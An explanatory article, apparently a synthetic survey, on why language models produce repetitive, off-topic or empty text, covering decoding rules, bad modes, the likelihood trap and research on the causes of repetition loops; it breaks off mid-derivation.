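# Degenerate but fluent-seeming text from language models: why it arises when they continue a text or fill a gap, and how it is detected

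## Continuing a text, filling a gap, and the ways the result can be bad

In research on language models, degenerate text is output that repeats itself, goes off topic or has no content, even if each short stretch of it is fluent. The term became common after Holtzman, Buys and colleagues showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that GPT-2, then one of the best text generators, repeated itself endlessly when a search procedure looked for its most probable output. The problem arises both when a model continues an opening and when it fills a gap between two passages.

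### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), introduces the idea with a sentence about the water of Walden Pond that breaks off after "so beautifully". Blue, green and clear are likely next words, while refrigerator is unlikely.

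Next-token probabilities also fix the probability of a whole text. The chain rule splits it into one factor per token, each conditional on all the tokens before:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The split is exact, so any error in the product comes from the individual factors. The product is the likelihood of the text under the model. Likelihood training raises this likelihood for the training texts, in practice by minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of the factors.

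Each factor in the likelihood is at most 1, so long texts have tiny likelihoods whatever their quality. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers use perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a model continues the Walden Pond sentence with the three tokens "clear and still", giving "clear" a probability of 0.25, "and" 0.5 after "clear", and "still" 0.125 after "clear and" (the numbers are invented). The likelihood of the three tokens, given the opening, is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 1/64, or about 0.016. Their negative natural logarithms are 1.386, 0.693 and 2.079, which average 1.386, and the exponential of 1.386 is 4. On average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A text with low perplexity is predictable to the model but not necessarily good.

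### From probabilities to text

The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate procedure, the decoding rule, chooses one. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again. It stops when the rule selects the end marker, a special token, or when the output reaches a preset length limit. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the many decoding rules in use, a handful of which account for most of the research on degenerate text.

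Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, but this does not always produce the most probable complete text, called the mode. If "blue" has a probability of 0.5 but no token after it has more than 0.2, a two-token continuation starting with "blue" has a probability of at most 0.10. "Clear and" is more probable, at 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, but greedy decoding misses it because it chooses "blue" first.

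Beam search partly fixes this by keeping several partial texts at once. At each step it extends each text by every token in the vocabulary and keeps the few most likely results. The number it keeps is the beam width. A width of 1 is greedy decoding, and a width of 2 is enough to find "clear and". Wider beams tend to find more probable texts, although an exact search for the mode is usually infeasible.

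The alternative is to draw the next token at random. Pure sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so a token with a probability of 5% comes up about one time in twenty. Most practical systems change these probabilities before sampling.

- Temperature divides the model's raw scores by a number t before converting them to probabilities, so that each token's probability is proportional to exp(score / t). Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, values above 1 flatten it, and as t approaches 0 the rule turns into greedy decoding.
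- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales what remains so that it adds up to 1.
- Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

The argument for top-p over top-k is that a fixed number of candidates suits few positions in a text. Hundreds of continuations are reasonable after some words and only one after others. The top-p set changes size automatically, and according to Holtzman and colleagues it usually contains between one and a thousand tokens.

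The table applies these rules to an invented vocabulary of four words, with rounded figures.

| Rule | blue | clear | green | refrigerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

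Low temperature makes "refrigerator" rare, whereas truncation rules it out. Here top-k also removes "green", which is a good word. Current systems often combine these rules. For example, Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, ran a reasoning model with temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. Operators can also add a penalty that lowers the score of tokens already in the text.

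### Two tasks with many right answers

In continuation, the model receives a prefix and writes what comes next. In infilling, it receives a prefix and a suffix and must write text that connects them. Donahue, Lee and Liang (2020), in *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks*, treat continuation as the special case in which the blank comes at the end of the document. When infilling, theSystem must choose how many tokens to write as well as which ones. Programmers use infilling daily in coding assistants. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, mention completing a half-written function and adding an import statement or a description of what a function does. They taught ordinary left-to-right models to infill by moving the middle of training documents to the end, after the suffix. In this setting, the end marker signals that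 the fill has joined the suffix.

Continuing a text and filling a gap both leave a great deal open. The first sentence of a story, for example, rules out very little of what might follow. Someone translating a French sentence into English has some freedom of wording but almost none of content. Holtzman and colleagues call tasks such as translation and summarisation directed generation, because the output is a constrained transformation of the input. The distinction matters for decoding. Welleck and colleagues cite work on Meta's Llama 2 models in which beam search did well on translation and similar tasks, but the same method is notorious for producing bad stories.

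The text after a gap narrows the choice of fill but doesn't determine it. If "leftover pasta" is blanked out of "She ate leftover pasta for lunch", "a sandwich" fits just as well but shares no words with the original. Donahue and colleagues used this example to explain why they didn't score fills by word overlap with the missing text. Code is somewhat easier to judge because an evaluator can run the completed program against tests, although many different fills can pass. Prose has no equivalent test, so an evaluator who calls an output bad has to say what is wrong with it.

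### Repetition, drift and empty text

The best-known illustration is from 2019. That February, OpenAI published an article about unicorns that GPT-2 had written using top-k sampling, and it was good enough to surprise researchers. Holtzman and colleagues later gave GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters, an opening in which a scientist finds a herd of unicorns in a remote Andean valley and learns that they speak perfect English. They varied only the decoding rule.

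Using beam search with a width of 32, GPT-2 Large began a competent science story that mentioned a study, the journal that had published it and the researchers' employer, the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México. It then repeated the university's name until the end of the excerpt. Pure sampling produced cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" that say "Lunch, marge", and a professor who complains about television reporters. With beam widths of 64 or more, GPT-2 Large and the larger version of GPT-2 stopped immediately after the prefix. GPT-2 is old, and its output should not be taken as representative of current models, but the example is still useful because the same network and prefix produced all three kinds of failure.

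**Repetition** means that the same span of text keeps recurring, word for word or nearly so, in a stretch called a loop. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a work on models with parts removed to save memory, gives an example in which the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" appears three times in a row. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes such tight loops from soft loops, in which a list keeps its form but its entries collapse into one answer, as when every line from the fourth on in a numbered list of rivers reads "Loire". Repetition alone does not make a text degenerate, since song choruses and legal forms repeat themselves for good reason.

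**Off-topic drift** occurs when a text leaves its subject but its sentences stay mostly grammatical. In another test by Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-2 continued a news item about young whales stranded on the coast of Western Australia. Under top-p sampling, the best rule in their comparison, the text didn't loop, but it moved from whales to petrels and ended on the prospects for "a few new fowl". A fill can drift from either the prefix or the suffix. Donahue and colleagues removed a sentence from a five-sentence story about Patty, who has been cooking for her friends and then sits down to eat with them. One model filled the gap with "She went to check the tv." The sentence is fluent and could follow the prefix, but it doesn't lead into the dinner in the suffix.

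**Empty text** adds nothing, though it stays on the subject or at least never contradicts it. For example, an article on a city's budget might continue: "There are many factors to consider, and each of them matters in its own way. It is important to look at the situation as a whole." The same two sentences would fit an article on whales. In the extreme case, the model outputs no text at all, as GPT-2 did with the widest beams.

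The categories overlap in practice, and the same output can be both a loop and empty. For example, OpenAI's developer documentation, *Structured Outputs*, warns that a model in JSON mode, which restricts output to a machine-readable data format, may emit "an unending stream of whitespace" up to the token limit if the instructions do not ask for JSON.

### Where the problem persists in 2026

Larger models and better training data made loops rarer in ordinary chat models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found little looping in several models trained to follow instructions, but a return of severe looping in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Every open reasoning model they tested looped at low temperature. One was given a competition problem about pairing letters into two-letter words. It counted the pairings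 correctly, then derived the same minor fact several times in different words, and finally repeated a single statement without end.

In *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues built arithmetic and logic problems to provoke loops. The closed commercial models they tested, since superseded, looped less often than the open ones but still looped sometimes. On two standard exam sets, the Gemini and Claude models in the comparison did not loop at all. Loops are therefore easier to find in small open models and on particular kinds of task than in everyday use of a leading system. Newer small models still loop, though. In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), which covers reasoning in many languages, the models with longer traces also repeated themselves more, and many of the long traces were loops.

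Compression can bring loops back into models that otherwise lack them. Jha pruned a 122-billion-parameter model to a quarter of its experts, the specialised sub-networks that process each token selectively. The pruned model looped until the token limit on 44 of 120 programming problems, while the unpruned model, with its weights stored at the same low precision, did so on none. This is one model under severe pruning, but the controlled comparison makes it hard to attribute the loops to anything else. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) reports that other pruned reasoning models typically began coherently, then repeated a fragment such as "Wait, no, I." for tens of thousands of characters. On a dice problem, one of them reached the correct value but started looping before stating it as the answer.

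Structured output is also prone to degeneration, especially when small models transcribe scanned pages. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) had models transcribe documents into JSON with fixed fields. They treated loops as an operational problem as well as a defect, because one runaway request occupies memory that other requests need. In some of their tests, it nearly doubled the computing time for a whole batch. The training recipe in *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) explicitly penalizes repeated fragments, which are common in long transcriptions.

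Diffusion language models fail in related ways, although they do not write from left to right. They start from a sequence of masked or random tokens and refine many positions in parallel, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains. In *Context Tokens are Anchors* (2026), the diffusion model LLaDA answered a question about how to prepare for cooking with advice to gather "all the ingredients ingredients needed". In *DSL-LLaDA* (2026), the same model gave short outputs by default and massively repetitive ones when the experimenters blocked its end marker. Another diffusion model, in *Locally Coherent Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), predicted several tokens at once that did not fit together. The decoding rule matters here, as it did for GPT-2. In *GRAFT* (2026), LLaDA repeated itself heavily when the rule fixed the most confident predictions first,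 but showed no repetition when it filled positions in random order. The problem did not appear in trial runs of 128 tokens because it built up only over the full 512.

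## Why the most probable continuation is often a bad one

With beam widths of 64 or more, GPT-2 wrote nothing after the unicorn opening. Wider beams tend to come closer to the mode, which is the single most probable continuation. The empty output doesn't show that GPT-2 had learned English badly, because a model can write well nearly every time a program samples from it and still have a mode that is empty, dull or repetitive. In some cases this would be true even of a model with no errors.

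### The mode and the typical sequence

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips, called the mode, is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result on every flip. The mode has a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so in practice nobody will ever see it. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is eleven million times less likely, at about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences. Davis Yoshida's thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), puts the chance of getting between 50 and 70 heads at about 97%.

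Information theorists call a sequence typical if its negative log-probability is close to the entropy, which is the average over the whole distribution. For the 100 flips, the entropy is 67.3 using natural logarithms. A sequence with 60 heads also scores 67.3, while 100 heads score 51.1, well outside the typical range. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) places human writing in the typical range too, because people write text that is neither random nor as predictable as possible.

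Yoshida's thesis gives an example closer to language, using four-word sentences such as "Joe eats delicious toast". Each of the four positions has one common word with a probability of 10% and 90 rare words with 1% each. The most probable sentence, or mode, consists of the four common words and comes up once in 10,000 sentences, whereas 66% of sentences contain only rare words. A search for the mode therefore returns the blandest sentence, even though nothing is wrong with the model or the data. Such blandness would spoil a story but might suit a technical manual.

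Similar arithmetic favours short texts. Suppose each extra token is a choice between two equally likely options. The total probability of all 20-token texts is then split among 2²⁰ candidates, about a million, while the empty text is a single candidate. If a model stopped immediately once in a million times and wrote 20 tokens otherwise, the empty text would still be its most probable output.

### How a perfect model can have a bad mode

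Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, developed this into an argument about training data. (MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, is the usual name for decoding by searching for the mode.) Suppose that an input has N good outputs, all equally probable, and that a fraction ε of the training examples contains junk instead, spread evenly over M bad outputs. A model that has learned this mixture perfectly gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/M. A bad output is therefore the mode whenever

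ε > 1 / (1 + N/M).

Suppose there are 10 bad outputs. A simple sentence with a subject, verb and object might have 20 valid translations, so more than 1/3 of the training examples would have to be junk for the mode to be junk. The abstract of a scientific paper can be written in many more ways. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ valid abstracts, as many as a hundred yes-or-no choices would produce, the threshold drops to 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. One junk example in a trillion is far above that threshold, so a perfectly trained model would have a junk abstract as its mode, even though sampling from it would produce junk only once in a trillion attempts.

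Yoshida and colleagues call this kind of junk, such as an empty output or a copy of the input, a low-entropy distractor. It takes few forms, so each gets a comparatively large share of probability. The assumption that all good outputs are equally probable is unrealistic, and a good output that was more probable than the others would raise the threshold. But even if only one example in a trillion were junk, that output would have to be about 10¹⁷ times as probable as the average good abstract to match the junk.

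Noise that can take many forms has the opposite effect. Suppose stories are drawn uniformly from a set of good 100-word stories, and each word is then misspelled with probability 1/10. A sampled story has ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (*MAP's not dead yet* mistakenly gives this probability as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of 0.9¹⁰⁰.) The most probable story has no misspellings, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong, so search produces clean text, which sampling almost never does.

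Common decoding rules such as top-p sampling and low temperatures already deal with noise of this kind by removing or shrinking the unreliable tail of improbable tokens, where most misspellings are. Methods that search for the mode have less protection against distractors. Translation systems often divide a text's log-probability by its length, which removes the advantage of very short outputs but not that of copies of the input, which are about as long as real translations.

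### Searching for the exact mode

The argument shows only that bad modes are possible. Checking whether real models have them requires finding the exact mode, which beam search can't guarantee. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, were the first to find exact modes for neural translation models on a full test set. Their program could not list every possible translation, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token translations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Instead, it used the fact that a partial text can only become less probable as it grows.

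The program uses the probability of the translation that beam search found as its initial threshold. It then explores possible translations one branch at a time and abandons a branch as soon as the partial text is less probable than the threshold. Whenever it finds a more probable complete translation, it raises the threshold to that translation's probability. At every step it tries the end marker before any other token, so it scores the empty translation first. If the empty translation is fairly probable, the program can discard most other branches after a few tokens. The search always finds the most probable translation, but its speed depends on the model. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the most probable text is NP-hard in general, by constructing models whose most probable text would reveal the solution to an arbitrary logical formula.

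Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to find a model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English news sentences. That translation was empty for 51.8% of them. Beam search with a width of 10 never returned an empty translation, and it translated well only because it missed the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, while exact search scored 2.1.

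Yoshida and colleagues extended the search to a story model, to LLaMA-7B (a general model that Meta released in 2023), and to two versions of LLaMA-7B that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Inputs | Empty modes | Search by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Base, English to German | 2,169 news sentences | 51.8% | Stahlberg and Byrne |
| Transformer Big, English to German | the same sentences | 25.8% | Stahlberg and Byrne |
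| MarianMT, Chinese to English | news sentences | 57.7% | Yoshida and colleagues |
| GPT-2 (345 million parameters), fine-tuned on stories | 1,571 stories without their last sentence | 28.7% | Yoshida and colleagues |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 instructions | 70.7% | Yoshida and colleagues |
| Alpaca (fine-tuned LLaMA-7B) | the same instructions | 16% | Yoshida and colleagues |
| Guanaco (fine-tuned LLaMA-7B) | the same instructions | 7.7% | Yoshida and colleagues |

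Some of the LLaMA models' non-empty modes were also bad. LLaMA-7B's mode often repeated the prompt, Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and Alpaca's was a placeholder for "no output" on 46 of the 1,000 instructions. These models are small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for the systems of 2026.

Most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer. The prompts for which Alpaca and Guanaco had empty modes were generally more open-ended. In translation, longer source sentences had empty modes more often, and in Stahlberg and Byrne's test nearly every sentence of more than 40 tokens did. MarianMT gave the empty translation less probability as the source got longer, but the decrease was too slow to offset the exponential growth in the number of valid translations.

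LLaMA-7B assigned the empty answer an average probability of 1.1 in 10,000. If the remaining probability were split equally among more than roughly 9,000 good answers, each would be less probable than the empty one. For Guanaco, the average was 2.5 in a million, so it would take roughly 400,000 good answers. A request for a poem easily has that many, but a request for the capital of France does not.

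Yoshida and colleagues then searched for the most probable text of an exact length, up to 12 tokens, to see whether the outputs were still bad when they couldn't be empty. Usually they weren't. For a Chinese headline about a bomb in a Thai tourist area, the most probable translation overall was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91, but the most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60. Given a story about Sarah, whose father buys her a telescope, the story model's most probable seven-token ending was "Sarah loved her new telescope", exactly what the human author had written. All 30 story endings in a random selection were grammatical and relevant.

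But the length has to suit the content. Some translations broke off mid-sentence, and a story about a girl choosing a birthday puppy got the five-token ending "Kaylee cried." Stahlberg and Byrne had already found that setting a minimum length doesn't solve the problem. When they required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, many of the most probable translations were only 30% to 50% of the source length. Restricting the search to translations of exactly the same length as the human one worked better, with a BLEU score of 37.9 against 37.0 for beam search on the same subset of sentences.

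### The likelihood trap

A 12-token text has little room for a loop, so good modes at that length don't rule out bad ones in longer text. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to rate continuations by a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 across a wide range of probabilities. Every continuation was exactly 30 tokens long, which also removed any advantage for short outputs. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, equivalent to a perplexity of 7, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues called this reversal the likelihood trap.

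One prefix that Zhang and colleagues used is a complaint about a company's phone menu. A continuation with a log-probability of −229 was gibberish, with a perplexity of about 2,000. One at −86 was sensible, with a perplexity of 18. The continuation at −23, with a perplexity of about 2, consisted of a few words followed by a copy of the complaint from its beginning. Fewer than 0.5% of random samples were more probable than the turning point, beyond which quality falls as probability rises. The problem is therefore rare in pure sampling and mainly affects decoding rules that favor probable text. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

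The term has since become broader. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, use it for both loops and dull vocabulary, including dull vocabulary in sampled text. They compared human writing with the output of standard samplers at about 100,000 token positions, using Qwen3-8B to rank the possible next tokens. The samplers mostly chose one of the top two candidates, while people more often chose one ranked third to twelfth or lower. Their proposed remedy lowers the scores of tokens that are common in any context and penalises recent tokens, more heavily when the model's scores are more spread out. The comparison is good evidence that truncated sampling makes wording too predictable, but it doesn't show much about the most probable whole text, since it was made one token at a time.

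Despite these problems, greedy decoding remains in wide use, according to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), which gives Google's Gemini report as an example. It seems sensible for questions with one right answer, where a good answer should also be probable. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether probable answers are more often correct, using eight decoding methods, six benchmarks and models of up to about eight billion parameters. Within a benchmark, the more probable answers were usually correct more often, especially in mathematics. But among 32 answers drawn for the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except the mathematics one. Switching to a decoder that found more probable answers didn't reliably improve accuracy. A high probability is therefore a better sign that the model can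 handle a question than that a particular answer to it is right.

One likely reason is that a correct solution can be written in many ways. The model assigns a probability to each exact wording, so the probability also depends on the solution's length and how conventional its phrasing is.

### The dispute over what a bad mode shows

Researchers disagree about why the most probable continuation is often a bad one. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) reports that they had puzzled over the problem for several years and had only qualitative intuitions about it.

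Stahlberg and Byrne argued that a translation model whose most probable output, or mode, is empty has failed to learn that a translation must convey the content of the source. Their results give this some support, since the larger and better model had half as many empty modes on the same sentences. Training choices also affect how often modes are empty. Label smoothing, a common setting in translation, trains a model to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct token and spread the rest over the vocabulary. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) reports more empty modes with label smoothing in all four translation directions tested.

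Small reductions in each token's log-probability add up over a long output, which can make an empty output more probable. In an example without smoothing, a 20-token translation has an average log-probability of −0.40 per token, or −8.0 in total, and narrowly beats an empty translation at −8.94. Lowering the average by 0.05 would bring the total to −9.0, and the empty translation would win. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) found that smoothing usually made the empty output beat the beam search result more often. Models that can give a token a probability of exactly zero had this problem much less.

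Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that researchers were wrong to judge a model by its mode, the single most probable output. They drew 1,000 samples per input from translation models and found that the samples matched human translations fairly well in length and word statistics, while beam search output strayed further. On held-out data, 7% to 29% of inputs, depending on the language pair, had an empty translation among their samples, and it appeared only about once in the 1,000. They concluded that the mode has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues similarly that completing a text requires estimating the whole distribution, while searching for the most probable string treats the task as a question with one answer.

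Eikema and Aziz are right that an empty mode (the most probable output) is evidence of almost nothing about what a model usually writes. But low probability can't be what makes the mode bad, because the 12-token translation of the Thai headline is good even though it is five times less probable than the empty one. The modes also don't look arbitrary, since the same few kinds of junk recur.

Yoshida and colleagues blame contaminated data, and for translation they have direct evidence. Yoshida's thesis reports that in about 0.39% of the 1.9 million German-English sentence pairs in Europarl, a widely used collection of European Parliament proceedings, the German side contains text and the English side is empty. At that rate, eight yes-or-no choices in a translation are enough to make the empty output more probable than any single good one. The thesis also cites an experiment by Ott and colleagues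 in which copies of the source in 1% of the training data lowered beam search's score by 3.3 BLEU points at a beam width of 20.

Developers can filter out empty examples, in which case any probability the model still gives to an empty output is an error by definition. But according to the thesis, filters miss partial cases, such as a German sentence meaning "And the lyrics continue:" whose English translation is just "And". A model trained on texts that break off after one word might reasonably give some probability to a text that breaks off before the first. This argument is plausible, but it makes the effects of bad data hard to distinguish from model error. The story model is a clearer case of error. Its fine-tuning data were much cleaner than translation data, yet it gave the empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000. Yoshida and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had not fully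 replaced GPT-2's original probabilities for the end marker.

Contamination and model error are therefore compatible explanations. Either can give a bad output a small probability, and the number of good alternatives determines whether that probability is enough to make it the most probable output. The evidence for the role of good alternatives is stronger, because it explains the effects of length and open-endedness whatever the source of the bad outputs. It also suggests why search may be safer with chat models, whose answers vary less. When Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a sonnet about language processing 20 times in July 2023, 18 of the answers began with "Upon".

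Contaminated training data explains loops less well than it explains empty or copied outputs. Some web pages repeat themselves, but a model can also loop on a sentence it has just composed, which no junk example could have contained. Much of such a loop's probability comes from self-reinforcement, in which each repetition of a span in the context makes the span more probable.

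## How a repetition begins

Self-reinforcement doesn't explain why a model repeats a span for the first time. Researchers disagree about whether the cause lies mainly in the training text or in what the network fails to learn from it.

### Words that many other words lead to

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2021) begins with a Markov model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone. A text can return to an earlier word and then continue differently, as in "I like it and I think". A repetition occurs only if the text goes through the same words twice in a row, as in "I like it and I like it and I".

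In a Markov model, matrix algebra gives the chance of such a return. Let B be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that word j follows word i. The i-th diagonal entry of Bᵏ is then the probability that a text starting at word i is back at word i after k steps. Fu and colleagues combined these entries into a repetition score,

R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / mᵏ,

where tr adds up the diagonal entries and m is the average number of different words that can follow a word. The exponent is 2k because the text has to make the trip of k steps twice. They call R the average repetition probability, although it can exceed 1.

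Under greedy decoding, every word has exactly one successor, so m is 1 and R can grow without limit. Because the vocabulary is finite, a greedy Markov text that never ends must eventually reuse a word. From then on, it repeats that word and the words that followed it, in the same order, forever.

Fu and colleagues also derived an upper bound on R that rises with a word's inflow, the sum of the probabilities that each other word leads to it. They concluded that human language itself causes repetition, because too many words lead to the same few successors. To reduce inflow, they merged strongly linked pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens before training. On Wikipedia text, this cut the share of repeated word sequences to 15.6%, compared with 19.5% for top-p sampling and 73.3% for greedy decoding. Human raters gave the merged version a better overall score than top-p sampling (3.80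 against 3.65) but saw almost no difference in repetition (3.40 against 3.38).

The theory applies to real language models only if the rest of the context changes the word-to-word probabilities by small random amounts. That assumption poorly describes the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, because a Transformer can use the whole context. When it reaches "I" again, it has access to what followed "I" last time and could continue differently. It often repeats the earlier continuation anyway, which still needs explaining.

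### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, looked for the cause of repetition in the training text. They measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences in a passage that duplicate an earlier one. Within each of five collections, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and biomedical papers, they sorted the passages from least to most repetitive and divided them into six parts with equal numbers of words. They then trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on each part. Under greedy decoding, the models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition.

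The weakness of sorting is that repetitive passages may also differ from the others in subject or style. Li and colleagues therefore trained on full collections but hid some repetitions from attention, the part of a Transformer that draws information from earlier tokens. In this method, called repetition dropout, they hid the occurrences of any two-word sequence that appeared more than once in a training passage, with a probability of 0.6. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

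| Training on Wikipedia text | Repeated two-word sequences in greedy output | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repeated sequences hidden | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| Human text, for comparison | 3.6% | – |

Hiding repeated sequences removed most of the repetition, but it also made the model worse at predicting real text. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 300 repetitions in human-written text. About half were grammatical words, a quarter were set phrases such as "pair of", and a quarter were words tied to the subject, such as the name of a lobster species in an article about it. Hiding the earlier mention noticeably lowered the probability the model gave to the repeated word only when it was a subject word. Reusing words from the context is therefore a good way to predict subject words, and likelihood training rewards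 it.

Li and colleagues also tested whether inflow matters separately from repetition. Merging all high-inflow pairs lowered the repetition rate from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the pairs that recurred within a passage, which affected about a quarter as many words, lowered it almost as much, to 43.6%. Merging an equal number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs instead raised it to 52.4%. This is good evidence that the merging method works mainly by removing repetition from the training text.

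The dropout result is less decisive about the data. It left the text unchanged and stopped the network from using earlier copies, so it could equally support an explanation based on copying inside the network. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, changed the text itself. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on three sets of 20,000 examples and counted how many greedy continuations ended in a loop:

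- 60.4% after training on ordinary Wikipedia passages
- 96.0% after training on passages made of 30 randomly chosen sentences
- 1.7% after training on random sentences selected so that any five neighbours shared at most one token, usually the full stop

Random sentences are unrelated to each other, so the only pattern that extends beyond a single sentence is that common words recur. Guan and Huang suggest that the model learns this pattern and little else over longer distances. When they also removed the recurring words, the loops almost disappeared. This is strong evidence that a small model's loops depend on repetition in its training text, though nobody could train a useful model on unrelated sentences.

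In a separate experiment, Guan and Huang trained GPT-2 on just 1,000 passages and tracked its predictions. Early in training, about 90% of the tokens it predicted were already in the context, so repetition is evidently one of the first things a model learns. This share fell as training went on. But when the model's loss on held-out text stopped improving, which is when developers often stop training, it was still predicting far more repeated tokens than real text contains.

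The training data may also explain why chat models loop less than the base models they come from. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, and the model's repetition rate fell from 47.8% to 15.1%. Fine-tuning instead on more repetitive Wikipedia sentences in the same format raised the rate to 54.1%. The two datasets differ in other ways, so repetition in the data may not account for the whole difference in results. Larger models also repeated themselves less, but in Meta's OPT family the gains shrank beyond 6.7 billion parameters, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself heavily.

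None of these results explains why the model repeats itself so much. Greedy output in the Wikipedia experiment had thirteen times as much repetition as human text, so the model was doing more than reproducing the repetition in its training data.

### Students that loop more than their teachers

Pipis and colleagues found a similar gap in reasoning models. They tested open models on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest, and drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping only if a long span recurred many times. Most of the models were distilled, meaning that they were smaller models trained on text generated by a larger one.

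| Model | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B, distilled from QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B, distilled from QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

OpenThinker3 1.5B looped more than seven times as often as its teacher, the model that generated its training text and that rarely loops. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. The student also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of its responses to the hardest and 13% of those to the easiest, which also supports this explanation.

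Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often reached the answer and then got stuck repeating lines that introduced it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached the answer more often on easy problems.

Duan and colleagues dispute the role of size and distillation. On their own loop-provoking problems, the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters all looped on about 30% of problems, while a distilled version of the 8-billion-parameter model looped on only 15%. But the older distilled Qwen models in the same test looped less as size increased, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also found fewer loops in larger models. It examined failed attempts at contest problems and counted how often a model returned to a line of reasoning it had already ruled out.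 Size seems to help in many cases but not all. Duan and colleagues didn't set out to compare students with their own teachers, so their results don't refute that part of the argument.

### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues give a short proof that a student can loop when its teacher wouldn't. Suppose there are n kinds of situation, all equally common in the training text. Situation i has its own correct next step, aᵢ, which the teacher takes with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the teacher takes an easy step, a₀, that is the same in every situation, such as restating a known fact.

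Now suppose that the student can't tell the situations apart. It must use the same probabilities everywhere, q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the others. Its average training loss is

L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ).

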